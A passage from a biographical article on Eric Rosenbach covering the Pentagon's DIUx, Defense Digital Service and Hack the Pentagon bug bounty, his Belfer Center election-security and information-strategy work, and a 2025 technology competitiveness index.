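As a Harvard professor in 2001, Carter had predicted that the military would come to depend on technology that companies developed for ordinary customers. Kirchhoff (2023), in *A Requiem for Defense Innovation*, recalls Carter's conclusion that the United States would have to be the "fastest adapter and adopter" of such technology. The Pentagon was badly set up for this because it usually writes detailed requirements, holds a long competition and signs a contract years later, by which time a startup may have run out of money.

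Carter announced the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx) in April 2015, on the first visit to Silicon Valley by a defense secretary in about twenty years. It opened that August at Moffett Field in California. Its staff could introduce companies to military buyers but had no quick way to sign contracts themselves. By May 2016, officials said the unit had been in contact with 500 entrepreneurs and had helped with 20 purchases. The armed services' deputy chief information officers, who should have been natural customers, were lukewarm about it, according to Breaking Defense's *SecDef Carter Unveils DIUX 2.0; Cans Current Leadership* (2016). The Navy's representative had seen "some value", and the Marine Corps representative thought it was too early to judge.

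A House Armed Services subcommittee thought the unit focused too much on one region, and proposed withholding a fifth of its 2017 funding until Carter reported how he had spent the earlier money. The full committee adopted the proposal in its bill and also doubted the whole idea, writing that commercial technology "will not provide an enduring warfighting advantage over near-peer adversaries", according to FedScoop's *Ash Carter launches DIUx 2.0 with new leadership, Boston office*. This is a serious objection, because China can buy or copy many of the same products. Carter's 2001 prediction offers a partial answer: if everyone can get the technology, the advantage goes to whoever uses it first. That makes the Pentagon's slow purchasing more of a problem, but it also means any lead will be short.

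In May 2016 Carter relaunched the unit as "DIUx 2.0". He replaced its director with a team of four partners led by Raj Shah, a fighter pilot and cybersecurity executive, and opened a second office in Boston, which partly addressed the complaint about geography. Doug Beck, an Apple vice president and Navy reservist, took charge of a new team of reservists. Carter also had the unit report directly to him instead of to the acquisition chief, Frank Kendall, which he said he could not let everybody do.

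The other important change was a faster contract. DIUx used a little-known legal power from 1958 that lets agencies make agreements outside the normal purchasing rules. The unit described a military problem, invited companies to propose existing products, and paid the best of them for a trial. If the trial succeeded, any part of the department could buy the product without negotiating again. Kirchhoff, one of the four partners, writes that the unit could close such an agreement in under a month and that it funded $250 million of trials in its first eighteen months.

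His best example is an app for planning the roughly 1,500 aerial refuelings that the air war against the Islamic State required each day. The unit delivered it in 132 days for $1.5 million, after a ten-year, $750 million Air Force program had failed to produce anything comparable. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the larger program was supposed to modernize the whole system for running air operations. But the Air Force was impressed enough to create its own software organization and put the app's project manager in charge.

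### The Defense Digital Service and "Hack the Pentagon"

While DIUx was meant to bring in companies' products, the Defense Digital Service (DDS), which Carter announced on November 18, 2015, was meant to bring in people. It was a small team of engineers and data experts who came to the Pentagon for a year or two to work on specific problems, such as sharing records with the Department of Veterans Affairs so that veterans could get their benefits. Its first director, the technology entrepreneur Chris Lynch, called the work a "tour of duty for nerds" (Garamone, *Defense Digital Service Emphasizes Results for Service Members*). Carter modeled DDS on a White House team that the Obama administration had created after the failed launch of its health insurance website, according to Nextgov's *Meet the New Head of the Pentagon's Digital Service Team* (2015).

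The team's best-known project was "Hack the Pentagon", the federal government's first bug bounty. In a bug bounty, an organization invites outsiders to look for security flaws in its systems and pays them for what they find. Large technology companies had run bug bounties for years, but anyone who probed a military website, even with good intentions, risked prosecution.

DDS won approval for the program in January 2016. The Pentagon gave participants legal permission to use specified techniques against five public websites, including defense.gov. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, recruited the hackers, arranged background checks, sorted their reports and paid the rewards. Technicians stood by to fix flaws as reports came in, and there was a procedure for stopping attacks on anything outside the agreed targets, according to the U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities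 in Department of Defense Websites*.

The program ran from April 18 to May 12, and the first report arrived after 13 minutes. The Department of Defense's *Hack the Pentagon Fact Sheet* (2016) gives these results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Registered participants | 1,410 |
| Reports submitted | 1,189 |
| Valid flaws, excluding duplicates | 138 |
| Total cost | $150,000, about half of it paid to hackers |

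Only about one report in nine was useful, so HackerOne's sorting mattered. The program cost less than $1,100 per valid flaw, and one participant earned the maximum of $15,000. The Pentagon estimated that an outside firm would have charged more than $1 million for a similar audit. Carter later wrote in *The Pentagon Must Think Outside of Its Five-Sided Box* that hackers found all 138 flaws on the first day. This is probably a slip, because the fact sheet lists 138 as the total for the whole program.

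The hackers found flaws that the Pentagon's earlier security tests had missed, which is good evidence for the method. The findings show less about the Pentagon's overall security, because the five sites were public and the published totals do not show how serious the flaws were. The longer-lasting result was probably a policy issued that November, which gave anyone who found a flaw in a public Pentagon website a legal way to report it, with or without a reward.

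Carter had announced both the program and the Defense Innovation Board on a trip to California in March 2016. The board was a group of outside advisers led by Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company, and could only make recommendations. At its first public meeting, in October, it proposed recruiting more computer scientists and appointing a chief innovation officer.

### Claims about Rosenbach's part

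The 2018 hearing biography credits Rosenbach with "forging and managing" DIUx, DDS and the board. His Harvard page now says "establishing and managing" and omits the board. Some accounts say he conceived DDS, a claim his speakers' bureau does not make. His Pentagon biography does not mention any of the three organizations.

Carter consistently took the credit himself. In a June 2016 article, which the Belfer Center republished as *Pentagon's First Bug Bounty Exceeded All Expectations*, he wrote that he had created DDS, and he praised Lynch but did not mention Rosenbach. Kirchhoff also treats all three bodies as Carter's. When both men moved to Harvard in 2017, Nextgov's *Ash Carter returns to Harvard* credited Carter with overseeing the start of DDS and DIUx, and mentioned Rosenbach only for his earlier jobs.

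This does not show that Rosenbach did little, because cabinet secretaries rarely name their aides in articles and a good chief of staff does much of his work out of public view. Government audits are also unlikely to show what he contributed, because auditors examine how an office spends its money and whether it meets its goals, and seldom ask whose idea the office was.

Carter announced DIUx before Rosenbach became chief of staff, so "establishing" is too strong unless it refers to the 2016 relaunch. DDS did begin during his time in the post, but it copied an existing White House team, so little of the idea came from the Pentagon. "Managing" is more plausible. Shah and Lynch ran the two offices from day to day, but once DIUx reported directly to Carter, someone in his immediate office, normally the chief of staff, had to handle its requests and its disputes with the purchasing staff. Rosenbach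 very likely helped to set up DDS and relaunch DIUx, and then protected both from the rest of the department.

### The two offices after Carter

By Kirchhoff's count, DIUx, DDS and the board together had little more than a hundred people and a budget under $100 million when Carter left office in January 2017. He concludes that they had real successes but did not change how the Pentagon buys large weapons. On Cyber.RAR's podcast *Defense Innovation?*, Rosenbach later discussed the department's trouble managing talent, its aversion to risk and its lack of central cloud computing.

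DDS lost its independence when the Pentagon decided in December 2021 to merge it with the Pentagon's artificial intelligence center and two data organizations to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The team's director presented the merger as a victory and a chance to grow (Englund, in *The rebels won*). In spring 2025, nearly all of the remaining DDS staff resigned while Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency took over much of the work of modernizing federal technology.

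DIUx nearly disappeared much earlier. Axios' *Saving a key bridge between Pentagon, Silicon Valley from the axe* (2024), drawing on a book by Shah and Kirchhoff, reports that the technology executive Sam Altman and the investor Marc Andreessen helped persuade the first Trump administration to keep it. Secretary James Mattis then became a strong supporter, and in August 2018 his deputy made the unit permanent and dropped "Experimental" from its name. Its budget later stagnated under two research chiefs who did not want the unit to grow, but had reached about $1 billion a year by 2026.

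Its leadership has been less stable. Beck, who had led the reservists in 2016, became director under Biden and left in August 2025, after Pentagon officials raised concerns about his donations to Democrats, according to Defense One (2025). In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth appointed Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs trader, and made the unit a Field Activity, a more permanent organization serving several military branches. West told DefenseScoop that he was cutting the unit's seven technology portfolios to three, with drones the first priority (*DIU aims to reduce the military's 'cost per kill'*, 2026). He also planned to publish scorecards of what the unit delivered to troops, a more demanding test than the meetings and purchases officials counted in 2016.

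West took leave in October to work on autonomous warfare, and Travis Metz replaced him. *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes 'leave of absence'* (Vincent, 2026) cites a source who said both men would report directly to Hegseth, as Shah had reported to Carter. News came on December 4 that the unit and the Space Force had picked three companies to build prototypes for a command-and-control project (DefenseScoop's *DIU, Space Force tap 3 companies for tactical C2 prototyping effort* (2026)).

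## Leading the Belfer Center and studying emerging technology, from 2017

Carter and Rosenbach moved from the Pentagon to Harvard, and in July 2017 they took over the Belfer Center, where Rosenbach had managed research a decade earlier. He has taught at Harvard since 2017 and has worked first on protecting elections and later on how countries compete in technology.

### Running the center with Carter

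Carter became director and Rosenbach co-director, according to Harvard Gazette's *Ash Carter to head Belfer Center*. Despite Rosenbach's title, Carter was clearly the senior of the two. They took over the center, which had more than 150 resident scholars, from Graham Allison, who had led it since 1995.

They divided the work partly by subject. In its newsletter that winter, the Belfer Center wrote that Carter was following military strategy in Asia, Russia and the Middle East and looking for ways to help workers whose jobs new technology threatened. Rosenbach covered cyberattacks and information operations, especially against elections. He probably also did much of the daily management, as he had for Carter at the Pentagon. His successor, Meghan O'Sullivan, called him "the backbone of the Center for many years" in the Belfer Center's *Passing the Reins*. Successors usually speak well of their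 predecessors, but Allison had also praised his management in 2011.

Carter died suddenly on October 24, 2022, and Rosenbach led the center without him for eight months. O'Sullivan, a Harvard professor who had worked on Iraq and Afghanistan in George W. Bush's White House, took over as sole director on July 1, 2023. Rosenbach stayed on as a senior lecturer and a member of the center's board. He said he looked forward to teaching more and to a new project on American security strategy for emerging technology.

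### The Defending Digital Democracy Project

During the 2016 presidential campaign, Russian intelligence officers stole and leaked Democratic emails, and other Russian operatives posed as Americans on social media. Rosenbach founded the Defending Digital Democracy Project in 2017 to help campaigns and election officials prepare for similar interference. He led it with Robby Mook, Hillary Clinton's campaign manager in 2016, and Matt Rhoades, Mitt Romney's in 2012. *The Digital Threat to Democracy*, from the Harvard Institute of Politics, lists both as senior fellows of the project. Having one manager from each party made it easier to approach candidates and officials who might otherwise have suspected a partisan motive. Security specialists from Google and Facebook also took part, and Kennedy School students worked directly with campaigns and election offices, according to the Belfer Center.

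Campaigns are hard to protect because they grow quickly, have little money for security and disband after election day. The Russians had broken into Democratic accounts by spear phishing, which means sending a particular person a message meant to trick them into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. The project's *Campaign Cybersecurity Playbook* therefore concentrated on cheap precautions, including a checklist of five. It recommended that campaigns at least move their data to a commercial cloud service, which has its own security staff, and turn on two-factor authentication, so that a thief with a stolen password would also need a second proof of identity, such as a code from the owner's phone. The secretaries of state of Kentucky and West Virginia issued the playbook to their candidates.

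The team began its work for election officials by visiting 34 state and local offices, observing the November 2017 elections in three states, and surveying 37 states and territories. In February 2018 it published a second playbook, which recommended keeping a paper record of every vote, auditing the results, and isolating sensitive systems from other networks. Another guide covered what to tell the public after an attack. The team also ran tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an invented crisis, such as a registration database failing on election morning while false results spread online. More than 160 officials from 38 states signed up for a round of these exercises in March 2018.

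Those numbers show that the project reached a large share of the people who run American elections, but not how many campaigns turned on two-factor authentication or whether the advice stopped any attacks.

One of the project's ideas, free security help for campaigns, outlasted the 2018 election. Campaign finance law restricts gifts from companies, so a security firm that helped a candidate for free risked making an illegal contribution. Mook and Rhoades worked on arrangements that would be legal, and in May 2019 the Federal Election Commission allowed Defending Digital Campaigns, a nonprofit that grew out of the project, to offer campaigns free and discounted security services.

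### Testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee

Rosenbach appeared before his former employer, the Senate Intelligence Committee, on March 21, 2018. According to the transcript, *Open Hearing* (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 2018), the chairman, Richard Burr, thanked him for his service on the committee and said, "Senator Hagel would be proud of you."

In his prepared statement, *Defending Digital Democracy*, Rosenbach divided responsibility for election security among the states, campaigns, technology companies and the federal government. The states run elections, but he said they were not equipped to face attacks from advanced foreign intelligence services. He wanted Congress to give them money and federal agencies to share more intelligence with them. He also wanted companies that sell election equipment to report breaches immediately, since 97 percent of the states and territories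 in his survey used such vendors. He proposed a team of experts, modeled on the Defense Digital Service, that could be sent to states in need.

Rosenbach's most debatable claim was that attackers had more places to get in because American counties and towns run elections in thousands of separate ways. Many officials thought this variety protected the country, since no single attack could change a national result, but he called security through complexity "a myth". Both arguments are partly right, because they concern different aims an attacker might have. Altering enough votes to elect a president would be very difficult, but an incident in a handful of counties may be enough to make people doubt the result. Rosenbach therefore stressed paper records and prompt public statements, which help officials prove that a count was right.

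Rosenbach asked more of the military and the NSA than he had as a Pentagon official. He wanted Cyber Command to take over the lead on information operations from Special Operations Command, and the NSA to give earlier warning of foreign campaigns against American democratic institutions. In 2012 he had argued against giving the NSA a domestic role. The two positions are compatible if the agency watches foreigners and passes warnings to others, but that separation is hard to maintain on social media, where foreign operatives were posing as Americans and talking to real ones.

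After the hearing, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that Congress had not yet approved any money to help states upgrade their security or replace old machines, and that five states still used machines that left no paper record. Two days later President Trump signed a spending law with $380 million in election security grants. Legislators had been negotiating the law for months, so Rosenbach's testimony can have had little influence on it. He made similar appeals to a Senate homeland security committee in April (Rosenbach, 2018, *America, Democracy and Cyber Risk*) and to a House appropriations subcommittee the next February (Rosenbach, 2019, *Eric Rosenbach on Election Security*).

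### The essays with Katherine Mansted

Rosenbach developed the ideas behind this testimony with Katherine Mansted, an Australian national security researcher. In *Can Democracy Survive in the Information Age?*, Rosenbach and Mansted (2018) argue that the openness of democracies makes them easy targets for information operations, the use of information to influence or disrupt another country's decisions. They give four reasons: free speech now takes place on platforms with few checks on what is true, long election campaigns give foreigners time to plan, technology companies care more about profit than security, and the government is badly organized to oversee or coordinate any of this.

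Authoritarian governments censor the internet at home to protect themselves, but Rosenbach and Mansted think this makes them brittle, because a government that depends on controlling information has more to fear from a leak or an uncensored debate than a democracy does. They therefore want the United States to announce that it will answer information attacks and that its response will always include an information operation. They also recommend better intelligence on foreign campaigns, labels on foreign bots and political advertisements, and a national data protection law.

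A large part of the essay is about artificial intelligence. In 2018 people still wrote most propaganda, and bots mainly spread it. Rosenbach and Mansted expected machine learning to change this in three ways:

- Software would infer people's beliefs and moods from their data, so that a propagandist could send each person a different message.
- Bots would write their own material, test it and adjust it, at almost no extra cost per reader.
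- Forged audio and video would become good enough to fool people.

The second and third forecasts have come true since language models and video generators became widely available. The essay's authors mostly assume, rather than show, that such messages change what people believe or how they vote. Rosenbach had been more skeptical of the technology seven months earlier, when he told the Senate that for the foreseeable future there would be "no substitute for human language processing and cognition" in dealing with national security threats. He was explaining why social media companies needed human moderators, and he underestimated how quickly machines would learn to handle language.

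*The Geopolitics of Information*, published by the Belfer Center in May 2019, widened the argument from propaganda to national power. The two authors call information "the world's most consequential and contested geopolitical resource". It lets states influence foreigners, make better decisions, create wealth and communicate securely. They argue that machine learning makes almost any data useful to a government, because the software that tags friends in photographs can also help identify military targets. States have therefore begun to hoard data, require companies to store it locally, and steal it. The authors suspect that China was behind the 2017 theft of 143 million Americans' records from the credit bureau Equifax, partly because Chinese developers lacked financial data of that quality. They also warn of attacks that corrupt data instead of stealing it, so that a bank or court relying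 on automated advice makes bad decisions without noticing.

They propose a national information strategy that includes a privacy law, stronger encryption, more visas for skilled workers, faster broadband and possibly new antitrust laws. They are more cautious about retaliation than they were in 2018. They still want to threaten authoritarian governments' control of information, but they now prefer disabling an attacker's computer systems to responding with counter-propaganda. They also admit that nobody understands how such contests escalate. In a later article for *Foreign Affairs*, they conceded that a national information strategy could become "Orwellian" without the right political leadership.

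The weakest part of the 2019 essay is its treatment of data as something like oil. A barrel of oil can be burned only once, but any number of countries can copy the same data. Most records are also useful only for certain tasks. Records of what Chinese shoppers buy on their phones help a company sell them more but are little help in steering a drone. The language models that came to dominate artificial intelligence a few years later learned largely from public text on the internet, which American and Chinese companies could both collect. Advanced chips were much scarcer, and the essay's recommendations do not specifically address them. In fairness, the essay stressed high-quality data, for which developers now pay large sums, and also favored attracting talent. But Washington's main move in the competition, from October 2022, was to restrict China's access to chips.

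### "Embedded endurance"

Rosenbach gave more practical advice in *Confronting Cyber Risk* (2021), a handbook for executives that he wrote with Gregory Falco, an engineer who studies infrastructure security. They call their approach "embedded endurance". Security is "embedded" when it is part of every department's work, not just the IT staff's. "Endurance" means planning to keep operating after an attack, since some attacks will succeed.

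If criminals encrypt a hospital's patient records and demand payment to unlock them, a hospital that relied only on keeping intruders out has to choose between paying and turning patients away. Under an embedded endurance strategy, managers would have checked beforehand how an attacker could reach each of the hospital's systems and what would happen to patients if it stopped working. They would have put infusion pumps on a separate network from email, kept copies of the records offline, and had nurses practice with paper charts. Surgery could then continue, although the break-in would still be expensive.

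Paper ballots do the same for an election. The approach works less well against theft, since a backup cannot make stolen records private again.

### The DETS Program and its technology index

Rosenbach directs the Defense, Emerging Technology, and Strategy (DETS) Program, which began as the project he planned when he gave up the co-directorship. According to the Belfer Center's *Defense, Emerging Technology, and Strategy*, the program studies defense policy, such as how to defend Taiwan, and new technologies, including artificial intelligence, autonomous systems and synthetic biology. It also studies how governments carry out strategies, since good plans often fail in execution. The program trains students and brings in officials to speak to them.

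Its most ambitious publication, the *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* (Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues, 2025), came out in June 2025 and compares 25 countries in five sectors. Most of Rosenbach's nine co-authors were research assistants or recent graduates. The team divided the sectors into 48 "pillars", such as computing power or launch capability, and collected more than 3,375 data points. They converted these to a common scale, weighted the scores and added them up.

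The team chose the sector weights by rating each technology from one to five on six criteria, including its contribution to the economy, its military uses and the risk to its supply chain. The team calls the weights provisional, and readers can change them on an online dashboard.

| Sector | Default weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | 35% | United States ahead of China; Europe also behind Japan, Taiwan and South Korea |
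| Artificial intelligence | 25% | United States well ahead; China and Europe roughly level |
| Biotechnology | 20% | United States narrowly ahead of China; Europe third |
| Space | 15% | United States well ahead; Europe behind China and Russia |
| Quantum | 5% | United States ahead, with China fairly close; Europe third |

Europe's overall score is about half that of the United States, and China's is about three-quarters. Japan and South Korea lead the remaining countries. Europe's score combines those of France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom. It excludes Switzerland, although the authors name the Swiss company Novartis as one of Europe's biotechnology giants.

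Changing the sector weights cannot put China in first place, because the United States leads in all five sectors. The weights of the pillars within a sector matter more, because they can change which country leads it. In artificial intelligence, the United States leads in money, computing power and algorithms, while China leads in data and human capital. In a simplified example with two pillars and invented scores, the United States has 90 for computing power and 60 for data, and China has 50 and 80. With equal weights, the United States leads by 75 to 65. If a user raises the weight of data to three-quarters, China leads by 72.5 to 67.5.

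The American lead in artificial intelligence therefore depends on a judgment that data matters less than everything else combined. That judgment was probably right, but it counts against the 2019 essay, in which Rosenbach treated data as the key to the technology.

Some of the index's omissions come from missing information. Chinese chip companies have a reason to hide their progress from American export controls. The United Arab Emirates controls a lot of computing power through the company G42, but this is not reflected in venture capital figures. The index also lacks usable data on Singapore's chip factories. It measures human capital in artificial intelligence by counting high-impact scientific publications, which misses engineers at companies that keep their work secret. The data date from about May 2025, and the authors say the index does not track short-term developments, a serious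 limit in a field where new models appear every few months.

A weighted total also hides bottlenecks. The Netherlands ranks fourteenth, yet the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. A government that controls a machine nobody else can build may have more power than one with a higher score. The text accompanying the index recognizes this problem, stressing that no country controls the whole semiconductor supply chain and urging the United States to work more closely with its allies. The index also does not measure whether a country can put its technology to use, the problem Rosenbach and Carter had faced with the Pentagon's purchasing system.

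The index is also Rosenbach's main recent statement on artificial intelligence. He and his co-authors say the United States has "a considerable advantage" but expect China and Europe to challenge it within a decade. They cite two Chinese releases from 2025, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, as signs that the lead was more fragile than people had assumed. They also warn that the country could lose talent because of cuts to research funding and the government's clashes with universities. Harvard had a stake in that argument because it was suing the Trump administration over research funding at the time, but the argument does not depend on Harvard's case. Rosenbach has published little else on the subject in 2025 or 2026, and nothing prominent under his name alone.

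### Advisory boards, teaching and outside work

In October 2022 the State Department named Rosenbach to its International Security Advisory Board, according to ExecutiveGov (2022). The board, which had recently resumed work after a dormant period, advises the secretary of state on arms control, cybersecurity and new technology. Carter and Allison had served on it before him, according to the Belfer Center. Rosenbach also joined the Defense Business Board, a group of private citizens who advise the Pentagon on management. Harvard's biographies do not give the date he joined.

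They also disagree about whether he is still a member. The Belfer Center writes that he "currently serves" on both boards, and the Harvard Kennedy School that he "previously served" on them. Pentagon records support the Kennedy School's account for the Defense Business Board. In a memo of April 23, 2025, *Concluding Service of DoD Advisory Committee Members* (Department of Defense, 2025), Secretary Pete Hegseth ended the service of the department's advisory committee members. *Pentagon orders sweeping cuts of DOD advisory group members* (Maher, 2025) reports that the order applied to every board whose members were not appointed by the president or Congress. It therefore covered the Defense Business Board, whose members the secretary or deputy secretary appoints. The deputy secretary could keep individuals for national security reasons, but there is no sign that he kept Rosenbach.

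Rosenbach's departure from the State Department board is less certain, because no official notice records it. The department renewed the board's charter for two years in June 2023, according to Justia's *Department of State June 2, 2023* (2023), so the charter needed another renewal in 2025. The Kennedy School's version is probably right about this board too, since the Belfer Center's biography is out of date about the other one.

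At the Kennedy School, Rosenbach teaches graduate courses on policy development, strategy execution and emerging technology. He also teaches two online courses, on managing cyber risk and on carrying out strategy in the public sector, and the school lists him with two executive programs for senior officials and managers. Harvard requires faculty to disclose outside professional work, paid or unpaid, and his latest disclosure lists a seat on the board of Bounce Imaging, which makes throwable cameras for police and soldiers, and consulting for Genworth, a long-term care insurer.
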